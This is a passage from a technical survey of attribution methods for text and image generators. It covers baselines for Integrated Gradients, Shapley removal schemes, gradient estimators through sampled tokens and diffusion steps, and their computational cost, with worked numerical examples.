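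The paper's benchmark suggests that the problem also depends on the model. The benchmark replaces the 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest with the padding token, then measures how far the log-probability of the correct next word falls. A larger fall means a better attribution. The texts come from LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. The comparison below is with Input × Gradient, which uses only the gradient at the actual input and so has no path.

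| Model | Random ranking | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Integrating along the path makes the results much worse on LLaMA. On Qwen and Gemma it makes no difference to the results but takes about 20 times as much computation. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models in general, which is a broader claim than these results support.

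In the same benchmark, the ranking of methods could also depend on how the test defined absence. The researchers ran the test twice, once replacing the removed tokens with zero vectors and once with padding. For Gemma-3 4B on German–English translation, Integrated Gradients beat the best of the paper's own methods by 0.145 with zero vectors. With padding, the paper's best method came out ahead, scoring −0.48 against −0.42 for Integrated Gradients. An attribution that starts from zero may have an advantage when the test also represents absence as zero. This is indirect evidence about baselines, because the attributions used a zero baseline both times.

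Padding tokens make short texts as long as the others in a batch so that a program can process them together. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) names the padding token's vector as the typical baseline for Integrated Gradients. Wang, Liu and Ren use the method to find the parts of a model's written reasoning that lead to its answer, and report that 30 to 40 per cent of the segments account for more than 80 per cent of the total attribution. It is unclear how much this figure depends on the baseline, because a padding vector has little learned meaning.

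The type of padding token varies between models. *Jacobian Scopes* uses a reserved fine-tuning symbol for LLaMA, a dedicated padding symbol for Gemma, and the end-of-text marker for Qwen. The end-of-text marker has a learned meaning, which is that the document is over. The researchers wanted to avoid such markers because these can act as attention sinks, so the padding results for Qwen warrant some caution.

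Models that take both images and text as input need a separate definition of absence for each. To test its attributions, *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with padding and image regions with a blurred copy. A blurred dog keeps its colour and rough outline, so the test measures the effect of losing detail more than the effect of removing the dog.

### Deletion and the empty string

Deleting a word shows what the model would have done without it, which is what most users want to know. But deletion may also change the meaning of the remaining text. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the "5" leaves "Age: 0", and the model responds as if the person were a newborn. *TabSHAP* therefore treats the field's name and value as a single player and deletes both, without substituting an average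 or placeholder.

Grouping also helps with prose, because players made of whole phrases or sentences produce fewer unintelligible fragments. Removing individual words can leave a sensible request, such as `Translate "The dog is" into French`, or a fragment such as `"black" into`, to which a chatbot will probably respond by asking what the user wants. If the score is similarity to the original answer, every word that turns such a fragment into an intelligible request gets credit for doing so.

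When every word of the prompt is deleted, Naudot and colleagues use the model's actual score on the empty string as the baseline, whereas Shapley's original game defines the value of the empty group as zero. If the reply to an empty prompt has a similarity of 0.2 to the original answer, the values assigned to the prompt's words sum to 0.8 rather than 1. A chatbot model's input is rarely empty even when the prompt is, because the program still adds the markers that open and close the user's turn.

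### Replacements and the dispute over how to draw them

Sampling a replacement word avoids both strange vectors and broken sentences, provided that the replacement fits. Researchers disagree about how to draw it. Conditional removal draws a word that fits the rest of the prompt. When it replaces "San" in "San Francisco", it nearly always draws "San" again, so the prompt rarely changes. Interventional removal ignores the other words, so it may produce a phrase like "purple Francisco".

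SHAP's original definition is conditional. Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi prefer because it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores, is interventional and uses a single fixed replacement. Janzing and colleagues (2020) also defended interventional removal on causal grounds. When a program sets one input by hand, the other inputs do not change in response, so replacements for them should come from their ordinary distribution. The objection to interventional removal is that it tests the model on inputs that never occur, such as "purple Francisco", and the model's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handles real text.

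*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen et al., 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional removal depends on the application. A loan applicant who wants a better score needs to know which inputs the model uses, and should prefer interventional removal. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may want correlated genes to share the credit, as they do under conditional removal. This seems right for generators as well. A developer debugging a prompt, like the applicant, needs to know which inputs the model uses. Someone checking whether an answer relied on confidential information is closer to the biologist, because the information may be present in several places.

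*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) criticizes both interventional and conditional removal. Lu uses "random baseline" for what others call interventional removal, and reserves "interventional" for sampling that follows a causal model of the data. Lu's example is the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT classifier labels as negative. According to Lu, "plot" contributes more to the negative label than any word except "confusing", but both kinds of sampling often rank it wrongly. In one coalition, conditional sampling produces "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gives a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" lowers that probability to 0.03. When the replacement is "script", restoring "plot" lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.71.

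Lu regards this as a bias introduced by the replacement and proposes replacements that are uninformative about the label. But if most plausible words in that position make the review more negative than "plot" does, then "plot" does make it less negative than an average word would. A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of that average, which is a reason to draw more samples. Lu's reference ranking also comes from testing rankings that language researchers proposed, and those tests need their own definition of absence.

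An autoregressive model predicts the next word from the words before it, so it can't directly draw a replacement that fits the words on both sides. Conditional removal therefore usually requires a second model.

### The mask token as a trained absence

Masked diffusion models do not need a second model, because training already teaches them to handle missing words. Guide Labs bases its approach to input attribution on this ability. In February 2026 the company released Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model that it presents as the first interpretable model able to trace any token it generates to its input, to human-readable concepts and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). The model generates text in blocks from left to right, filling in the tokens of each block in any order.

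In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs. If the model wasn't trained on such inputs, its response shows how it extrapolates, not what the removed word contributed. Autoregressive training doesn't cover them, because every position before the predicted token holds a real token. Steerling's pretraining does, because it masks each block at its own random rate $t$, and the model learns that the mask means "no information at this position".

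For Shapley values the argument is even better than Madsen and colleagues make it. Consider one token in a block of $n$ tokens. The chance that training leaves exactly the set $S$ of the other tokens visible is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^{|S|}\, t^{\,n-1-|S|}\, dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

This is the Shapley weight of coalition $S$. With four tokens, the other three are all visible a quarter of the time and all masked a quarter of the time, and each of the six patterns in between has a probability of 1/12. Within a block, training therefore covers coalitions in proportion to their Shapley weights. In a masked model with one masking rate for the whole text, this holds for the whole text. Fine-tuning could weaken the match if it masks answers but not prompts.

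Masking an input also makes its removal conditional. A well-trained masked model predicts a word by averaging over everything that might be under the other masks, given the visible text. When the score is the probability of a single masked word, this average is SHAP's original value function, and the model computes it in one pass. Masking therefore has the drawbacks of conditional removal. If the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower earlier, masking "France" in "The capital of France is" will hardly lower the probability of "Paris", because the model can infer the hidden country.

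Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token's vector as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token are states the model was trained on, although they describe the whole path that way. Training either leaves a token alone or replaces it completely, so the network never receives a vector halfway between a token such as "France" and the mask. Even at a masking rate of 0.5, about half the tokens are fully masked and the rest are unchanged. The network may still behave sensibly on these blends, and plots of the gradient along the path, like those in *Jacobian Scopes*, would help show whether it does.

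Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the fall in a logit when the mask replaces one token. A second mismatch is that Integrated Gradients can give a different number if all the tokens move away from the mask together. In the product example, removing either input loses the full value of 1, while Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. If only one token moves and the others stay fixed, its attribution equals the fall in the logit by completeness, but two forward passes give the same answer without gradients. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes this one-word-at-a-time variant as Sequential IG.

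That paper lists zero, mask, padding and mean-vector baselines for RoBERTa, an older model that also learned to fill in masked words. RoBERTa's training hid only about 15 per cent of the words at a time, so it prepared the model for single masked words but not for a fully masked sentence. Whether a model has learned to treat masked input as absent therefore depends on which masks were used in its training, and diffusion is only one way to provide them. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work had added masking during fine-tuning, so developers could try the same with an autoregressive model.

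### Baselines as contrasts

One can reply to Guide Labs that no baseline is wrong in itself. Each one defines the contrast that the attribution explains, such as "why this text rather than that one?" On this view, the usual mistake is failing to state the contrast.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain how FinBERT, a classifier of financial language, scores "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Their baseline is "The company reported financial statement for this year." The score rises from −0.04 for the baseline to 0.94 for the original sentence. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.95 of this 0.98 increase to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". "The company reported" receives zero because it appears in both sentences.

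This attribution compares "strong" with a blank, so the 0.95 is the effect of including the word at all. If the baseline were "weak", the same method would measure the difference between strong and weak earnings, which is probably larger. Neither number is the true importance of "strong". Chen and Guo prefer this method to Integrated Gradients because it uses only actual words, not the vectors between them.

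A baseline can also be a software default. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default Integrated Gradients baseline in Captum, an attribution library. For layer conductance, a related method, it uses a baseline that replaces every token with the one whose ID is 0. Among the models in the study, token 0 is an exclamation mark in Phi-2 and the symbol for an unknown word in Llama-2. The same code can therefore compare a story with a row of exclamation marks in one model and a row of unknown-word symbols in another.

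Some baselines force a feature's attribution to zero. *LIG* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients within the layers of a transformer, considers a baseline built from the vector of the token whose output it is explaining. That token is then identical in the input and the baseline, so its attribution is zero however much it matters. *LIG* instead takes the token's attribution from a zero baseline and rescales it. If the other tokens' attributions add up to 6 with the zero baseline and 4 with the token-based one, an attribution of 3 becomes 3 × 4/6 = 2. The result is usable, but it combines attributions from two baselines, and by completeness the other tokens' 4 already accounts for the whole change in output from the token-based baseline.

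The contrast view only partly answers Guide Labs' objection. A model's response to a row of zero vectors is a fact about the model, and subtracting it from the actual score is legitimate. But most people who ask for an attribution want to know what a word contributed compared with not having the word, and the subtraction measures that only if the model handles zero vectors as it would missing words. Stating the contrast lets a reader notice the difference between the two comparisons but doesn't remove it.

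### Prompts for image generators

Image diffusion models are trained with a null prompt, used in guidance, that represents the absence of the whole prompt. An attribution against this baseline divides up the difference between the image the user received and the one the same seed would have produced with no prompt. If the image produced with no prompt already shows a dog, the word "dog" may get little credit for the dog in the user's image.

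The null prompt covers only the empty coalition. "A small dog wearing a red hat" has seven words and therefore 128 coalitions, of which guidance training deliberately covers two, the full prompt and the empty one. Some of the others are good captions, such as "a dog wearing a hat", but others are not, such as "small wearing a". Treating "a small dog" and "a red hat" as single players, as *TabSHAP* does with table fields, removes many of the worst cases.

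Blanking a word inside the model can leave information about it in other vectors. A text encoder, a separate network, first turns the prompt into one vector per token. A program could replace the vector for "dog" with the null prompt's vector at the same position. But in Stable Diffusion's encoder, each vector also carries information from the words before it, so the vectors for "red" and "hat" still contain information about "dog", as do the vectors at the padding positions after the last word. To remove "dog" completely, the program has to delete the word from the text and run the encoder again.

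Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the encoded null prompt to the encoded real prompt, and the network was not trained on the points in between. Guidance does not use those points either, because it combines the network's predictions for the two prompts, not the encoded prompts themselves. At $w = 0.5$, guidance runs the network once on each prompt and averages the predictions, whereas Integrated Gradients, at the midpoint of its path, runs the network once on the average of the two encoded prompts.

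### The starting noise

The starting noise influences an image as much as many words do, and an attribution can include it. Stable Diffusion's compressed image typically has 4 channels of 64 by 64 values, or 16,384 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of these numbers average 1, so the norm (length) of the whole vector is close to

$$\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$$

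It varies by only about 0.7 from one draw to the next. The network therefore starts from vectors of almost exactly this length.

Zero is an unrealistic baseline, even though it is the average of all possible noise. Its norm is 0, and the midpoint of the straight path from it to the actual noise $z$ has norm 64, while typical noise has a norm of about 128. A second random draw $z'$ is a more realistic baseline, and the attribution then explains why $z$ produced a hat when $z'$ didn't. The straight path between them still passes through unrealistic inputs. Halfway along, each value is the average of two independent draws and has a variance of 1/2, so the norm is about $128/\sqrt{2} \approx 90.5$, more than 50 standard deviations below the typical norm. The network is still conditioned on the noisiest step, where it was trained only on full-strength noise.

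A curved path avoids this:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\, z' + \sin(\theta)\, z, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le \pi/2$$

Since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, each value keeps a variance of 1 all the way, and every point on the path is a perfectly ordinary sample of noise. To compute the attribution for value $i$, a program multiplies the gradient at each point by the rate at which that value is changing there, and integrates:

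$$A_i = \int_0^{\pi/2} \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\theta))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\theta}\, d\theta$$

Completeness survives, because the integrand summed over all values is still the rate at which the score changes along the path.

The curved path always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs that start at the same value and end at the same value, because it applies the same cosine and sine to every value and so keeps the two inputs equal throughout. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claimed that only the straight line has this property, but the curved path is a counterexample, like those found in later papers. Some paths of constant norm lack the property. For example, a path that rotates the noise in the top half of the image and then the noise in the bottom half also keeps the norm at 128, but it treats interchangeable values in different halves differently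 because the one in the top half changes first. The uniqueness proof of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn relies on stronger conditions than this symmetry, so the curved path does not contradict it.

The curved path can, however, give a nonzero attribution to an input that hasn't changed. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(1, -1)$ and input $(1, 1)$, which have the same norm. The score rises from −1 to 1. On the straight line, $x_1$ stays at 1, so $x_2$ gets the full 2. On the curve, $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.41 and returns to 1, and the attributions are −0.57 for $x_1$ and 2.57 for $x_2$, which still add up to 2. This would matter to a developer who redraws the noise in one corner of the image and wants to credit only that corner. The developer can fix this by rotating only the redrawn values and holding the others fixed.

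Shapley values do not need a path. The players can be patches of the noise, and replacing a patch of $z$ with the same patch of $z'$ makes it absent. Because all the noise values are independent, any mix of patches from the two draws is also an ordinary noise sample, so every coalition is as typical an input for the network as the original. The dispute over removal does not arise either, because the present patches carry no information about the absent ones, which makes conditional and interventional sampling equivalent. The choice of $z'$ is still arbitrary. Using a single draw explains the image relative to one other image, and averaging over many draws explains it relative to the range of images the prompt usually produces.

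## Taking gradients through sampled tokens and denoising steps

Integrated Gradients requires computing gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. In a text generator, these gradients don't capture the jumps in the score that occur when the generator picks a different token. Image diffusion with a fixed seed has no such jumps, but backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and computation.

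### What happens at a sampled token

A program can sample from a toy model with only two tokens, "noir" and "blanc", by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Fixing the seed keeps the random numbers the same along the whole integration path.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how far the vectors for "black" and "dog" have moved from the baseline (0) to their actual values (1). Suppose the logit of "noir" exceeds the logit of "blanc" by

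$$z = -2 + 3x_1 + x_2$$

The probability of "noir" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which rises from 0.12 at the baseline to 0.88 at the input. The score is 1 if the model writes "noir" and 0 if it writes "blanc".

Suppose the two random numbers are equal. The model then outputs "noir" whenever $z$ is positive. On the straight path, $z = -2 + 4\alpha$, so the token changes halfway and the score jumps from 0 to 1. The score is constant everywhere else, so its gradient there is zero. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 0 to both words, and the attributions sum to 0 instead of 1. Using more steps along the path doesn't change this. Baseline Shapley with the same seed gives 1 to "black" and 0 to "dog", because "black" alone is enough to make $z$ positive.

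Averaging these gradients over many seeds doesn't help either. The jump is in a different place for each seed, but each seed's gradient is zero at almost every point, so the average gradient is zero too. The average score, however, is $p$, which rises smoothly. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves more generally that when a function has jumps, the average of its sampled gradients almost surely fails to converge to the gradient of its average.

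### Explaining the expected score instead

The remedy is to average first and differentiate afterwards. If $s(y)$ is the score of an output $y$, the expected score for a prompt $x$ is

$$F(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, s(y)$$

The scores of the individual outputs are constants here, and only their probabilities depend on the prompt. These probabilities are smooth functions of the prompt's vectors in an ordinary network. Since the gradient of $P$ equals $P$ times the gradient of $\log P$,

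$$\nabla F(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, s(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The last form is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling from the model. Statisticians call $\nabla \log P$ the score function, which is unrelated to the score $s$, and reinforcement learning researchers call the estimate REINFORCE.

To compute an attribution, the program generates several answers at each point on the path. It feeds each answer back into the model to get the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the prompt's vectors, multiplies this gradient by the answer's score, and averages the results. The score doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a human rating or a word count. If the score depends directly on the prompt, such as when it measures how well the answer fits the request, the gradient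 has an extra term for that dependence.

Halfway along the toy path, $p$ is 0.5. A sample of "noir" gives "black" a gradient of $1 \times 3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.5$, and a sample of "blanc" gives 0 because its score is 0. The average is 0.75, the correct slope of $p$ there.

Over the whole path, "black" gets 0.57 and "dog" gets 0.19, which add up to 0.76, the rise in the probability of "noir". The total is not 1 because the attribution now covers all seeds. In 76 per cent of them the token changes from "blanc" to "noir", in 12 per cent it is "noir" at both ends of the path, and in 12 per cent it is "blanc" at both ends. The attribution therefore explains how often the model writes "noir" rather than why one particular run produced it.

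Completeness holds only on average, because each estimate contains random error. A large residual can come from too few points on the path or from too few samples at each point.

Subtracting a constant from every score reduces the random error. This doesn't bias the result, because $\nabla \log P$ averages to zero over the model's own outputs. With 0.5 subtracted at the midpoint of the toy path, a sample of "noir" gives $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ and a sample of "blanc" gives $-0.5 \times -1.5 = 0.75$, so both give the exact gradient. The error never cancels completely in real models, but the average score is usually a good constant to subtract.

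GRPO, a popular method for training language models, generates a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. That average includes the answer being scored, which multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ answers. With four answers, attributions computed this way would add up to only three quarters of the correct total. This does little harm in training because popular optimisers largely ignore the size of a gradient, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out. For attribution, the program should subtract the average score of the other answers instead.

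### Why longer answers give noisier estimates

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too:

$$\nabla \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens. Given the text before it, each term averages to zero. Terms from different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up.

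Suppose the score depends only on whether the first word is "noir", and the model then writes 99 more tokens. Those tokens don't affect the score, but each adds a random term to the gradient. These terms average to zero across samples but don't cancel within any one sample.

Wei and colleagues show that if the score lies between 0 and 1 and the squared norm of each token's gradient averages at most $C$, the variance of a single-sample estimate for an answer of $H$ tokens is at most $CH$. If the variance grows in proportion to length, an answer ten times as long needs ten times as many samples for the same precision, and each sample has ten times as many tokens, so the program generates 100 times as much text. For scores that accumulate over the answer, such as a count of polite words, standard bounds grow with the cube of the length.

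In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how gradient variance grows with answer length on Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 128 answers to one maths question and measured the squared distance between each answer's gradient and the average of all 128. This rose roughly in proportion to length. However, they measured gradients for weights in the model's last layer, and gradients for prompt vectors could behave differently. If later tokens depend mostly on the text just before them, they contribute less to the prompt's gradient, and its variance grows more slowly.

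A program can remove some of the noise when parts of the score are determined before the answer is complete. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) removes every term that pairs a token with a reward earned before that token was sampled, since a token can't affect an earlier reward. In the example of the first word, this removes all 99 irrelevant terms. This doesn't help when the score depends on the complete answer, as similarity to the original does.

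### Relaxing the choice

Another option is to replace the choice of a token with a smooth approximation. The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation adds the same random numbers $g_k$ to the logits $\ell_k$, but instead of picking the highest total it gives every token a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(\ell_k + g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The program then feeds the weighted average of the token vectors back into the model. The temperature $\tau$, which is separate from the temperature used in ordinary sampling, controls how close this average is to a single token. When $\tau$ is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on one token.

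With a low temperature, the jump becomes a steep slope that the evaluation points along the path can miss. In the toy example, if the score is the weight on "noir" and $\tau$ is 0.01, the weight rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a small fraction of the path. The attributions should sum to 1, but with 50 points they sum to 2.0 if a point falls exactly on the middle of the slope and to 0.28 if the middle falls halfway between two points.

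At $\tau = 0.1$ the slope is gentle enough for 50 points to give the right total, but the model receives more blends of "noir" and "blanc", which never occurred in its training text. Across random seeds, about 15 per cent of the draws at the midpoint of the path give both words a weight above 5 per cent.

*Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a model that makes a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. Halving the temperature halves the number of samples that carry a gradient and doubles the size of those gradients, so the average gradient stays about the same while the variance doubles. Changing an early decision also changes the context of every later one, as changing an early token does in generated text.

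A relaxation also changes what the attribution explains. Completeness holds for the relaxed model, in which later steps take blends of tokens as input, and the original model may behave differently. According to *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), using soft updates throughout a simulation of reactions fundamentally changes its dynamics.

The straight-through estimator tries to avoid this by using the real token in the forward pass and the relaxed gradient only in the backward pass. The model never receives a blend, but the gradient may be wrong. Let $v$ be 1 for "noir" and 0 for "blanc", and compare the scores $v$ and $3v^2 - 2v^3$. Both are 0 for "blanc" and 1 for "noir", so they agree on every sampled text. But the estimator uses the score's slope at the sampled token. At either token, that slope is 1 for the first score and 0 for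 the second, so every attribution for the second score is 0.

He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that, for common discrete variables, no slope-based estimator of this kind is exact for every differentiable function. The basic straight-through estimator is exact for linear functions, and a refinement called ReinMax is exact for quadratic ones. Neither result applies to the layers that process a token in a language model, because those layers are neither linear nor quadratic.

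According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature gives the straight-through estimator low bias and high variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which studies image generators that use discrete tokens, finds a bias that need not disappear as the temperature goes to 0. The function $3v^2 - 2v^3$ supports the second finding because its slope is zero at both tokens, whatever the temperature.

### Re-scoring avoids the choice

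Re-scoring keeps the original answer, so the program never samples a new token, and the log-probability it differentiates is smooth for an ordinary network. Each point needs only one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the answer, and the gradient has no random error.

At each point on the path, the formula for the expected score averages the re-scoring gradients of many answers, weighting each gradient by its answer's score. Those answers are generated from the altered prompt, while re-scoring uses the original answer throughout.

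| Method | What the attributions divide | "black" | "dog" | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Whether this run writes "noir" | 0 | 0 | No |
| Expected score | How often the model writes "noir" | 0.57 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Relaxation, same seed, $\tau = 0.1$ | The weight on "noir" in a model that can read blends | 0.75 | 0.25 | Only if averaged over seeds |
| Re-scoring | The log-probability of "noir" | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |

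All the methods except the fixed seed give "black" three times as much importance as "dog". The ratio is the same here because both words act only through $z$. In a real model the ratios can differ between methods, since changing the score alone reorders the words.

When the model's probabilities are available, re-scoring is the better choice for most questions about an existing answer. The expected score is noisy, but the noise is acceptable for questions about a tendency, such as how often a system prompt leads to a refusal.

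### The gradient of a generated image

With a fixed seed, a generated image is a smooth function of the encoded prompt $c$. Write one denoising step as $x_{t-1} = \Phi_t(x_t, c)$. The prompt affects $x_{t-1}$ directly, because the network reads it, and indirectly, because $x_t$ already depends on the prompt through earlier steps. The chain rule adds the two effects:

$$\frac{d x_{t-1}}{d c} = J_t\, \frac{d x_t}{d c} + B_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial x_t}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial c}$$

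$J_t$ and $B_t$ are Jacobians, tables of the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. The starting noise $x_T$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so the recursion starts from zero. Applying it $T$ times gives the gradient of a score $s$ of the finished image:

$$\frac{d s}{d c} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_0} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\, B_t$$

Each term is the direct effect of the prompt at one step, carried through all the later steps to the finished image. The term for $t = 1$, the last denoising step, is just the direct effect, because no steps follow it. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of sum for the network's weights and notes that prompt vectors can be treated the same way. The starting noise enters only once, so its gradient is a single product, $\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_0} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T$.

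Guidance multiplies $B_t$ by the guidance strength $w$, since only the prediction with the real prompt depends directly on $c$. The prediction with the null prompt still needs a backward pass, because it takes $x_t$ as input, and $x_t$ depends on $c$ through the earlier denoising steps.

Suppose an image is a single number and each of three denoising steps computes $x_{t-1} = 0.5\,x_t + c$. The derivative of the final image with respect to $c$ is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$, where the terms come from the last, middle and first steps, respectively.

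### Vanishing, exploding and rough gradients

With 50 steps, the first step's contribution to the gradient passes through 49 Jacobians. If each Jacobian shrinks it by 10 per cent, 0.6 per cent of it remains, while 10 per cent growth at each would enlarge it 107-fold. A real Jacobian can shrink it in some directions and enlarge it in others.

Most evidence on this comes from researchers who fine-tune generators by sending the gradient of a reward, such as an aesthetic rating, back through the steps. *EasyTune* (2026), which deals with generated human motion, finds that the product of Jacobians rapidly decays towards 0 for the early, noisy steps. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, warn that the product can amplify or attenuate gradients exponentially. (Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion with the same step-by-step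 sampling.)

A vanishing gradient is a defect in training because the early steps stop learning, but it may be correct for attribution. If small changes at an early step have no effect on the finished image, the derivative should be close to zero. Large changes at the same step may still move the dog or remove its hat, and Integrated Gradients can detect this only if some point on its path lies where the image is changing.

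Large gradients cause trouble when they also vary quickly along the path. Suppose the score at position $\alpha$ is

$$f(\alpha) = \alpha + 0.01 \sin(100 \pi \alpha)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 with a ripple of only 0.01, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 3.14 in either direction. With 50 evenly spaced points, every point falls where the ripple adds most to the slope, and the Riemann sum gives 4.14. With 60 points, it gives the correct value of 1. The 50-point spacing was chosen to produce this error, but the example shows that a ripple too small to notice in the score can make an attribution badly wrong, and that adding points can change the result abruptly.

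Averaging over seeds smooths such ripples, but steep slopes require many seeds. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the variance of gradients taken through the sampling process is bounded by the square of the function's steepest slope, and that for highly variable functions it can exceed that of the REINFORCE estimate.

REINFORCE also works for image diffusion if the sampler is stochastic. Each denoising step then draws the next image from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the prompt, so the step has a log-probability, just as a token does. REINFORCE sums the gradients of these log-probabilities along the recorded images and multiplies the sum by the score, without backpropagating between steps. The result explains an average over seeds, and its noise can build up over steps as it does over tokens. Wang and colleagues consider direct gradients more sample-efficient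 because of this noise.

### Memory and shortcuts

A backward pass needs the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computed during the forward pass. If one forward pass produces 10 gigabytes of activations (a hypothetical figure), 50 steps with two passes each produce 1,000 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor can hold.

Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the image between steps. During the backward pass, the program recomputes the activations one step at a time and discards them after use. Stable Diffusion's compressed images have 16,384 values each, so storing all 51 images of a 50-step run takes about 3.3 megabytes. *DITTO* (2024), a method for controlling music generators, reports that checkpointing doubles the number of model calls. *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024) says that memory use no longer depends on the number of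 steps, which is true apart from the small stored images. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses checkpointing.

The program also doesn't have to build any Jacobian. A single $J_t$ for Stable Diffusion would have 16,384 × 16,384, or about 268 million, entries. *DIA* (2025) explains that the program can start from the gradient of the score and multiply it by one step's Jacobian at a time, which an ordinary backward pass does without constructing the matrix. Both techniques give the exact gradient, apart from rounding.

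Fine-tuning methods often block part of the gradient through the denoising steps. DRaFT-K sends the gradient through only the last $K$ steps, and *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that earlier steps receive no gradient. DRTune keeps the direct effects of the steps it selects but blocks the gradient from passing between steps. *LeapAlign* (2026) argues that this loses useful information, and scales down the gradient between steps instead of removing it. Dou and colleagues send the gradient through only one step, and report that this takes about 90 per cent less computation than the full gradient and often works better for optimisation.

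These shortcuts are unsafe for Integrated Gradients. In the one-number example, the correct derivative is 1.75. Keeping only the last step gives 1. Blocking the gradient between steps gives 3, because it counts each step's update in full and ignores how later steps shrink it. All three values have the same sign, which is enough for training because it needs only a direction that raises the reward. Integrated Gradients also depends on the size of the derivative, so for a change in $c$ from 0 to 1, the attributions would miss the score difference by 0.75 with the first shortcut and 1.25 with the second.

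### The cost of one attribution

With 50 points on the path, 50 denoising steps and two guidance passes per step, one attribution takes

$$50 \times 50 \times 2 = 5{,}000$$

forward passes through the network, plus the matching backward passes. Generating the image took 100. Checkpointing adds nearly 5,000 more forward passes for the recomputation.

A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass if the program needs gradients only for the prompt, not the weights. The total compute is then equivalent to about 15,000 forward passes, or to generating 150 images. If an image takes five seconds, the attribution takes about twelve and a half minutes on the same hardware. This covers every word of the prompt at once, but only one score and one seed, so an average over 20 seeds would take more than four hours.

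The path points are independent, so several processors can handle them in parallel, but the 50 steps for each point must run in order. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) gives a similar estimate for training, where sending a gradient through 50 steps makes each iteration take about 50 times as much computation. Re-scoring a text with the same number of path points takes only 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

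### How closely the attributions add up in practice

Re-scoring removes the jumps that come from picking tokens, but some networks also make discrete choices internally. Nguyen's experiments use OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses the few sub-networks (experts) that process each token. As the prompt's vectors move along the path, the router's selection can change suddenly, which makes the output jump.

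For example, if a score equals $x$ below one half and $x + 1$ above it, the score rises by 2 between 0 and 1, but its gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives an attribution of 1, which misses half the change however many points the program uses to approximate the integral.

Nguyen tested this on 60 questions by running Integrated Gradients in two ways. In one, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. In the other, the program reused the experts chosen for the real input at every point, so only their continuous weights could change. The residual is the total gap over all generated tokens as a percentage of the total score change, and it can exceed 100 per cent when the sum overshoots.

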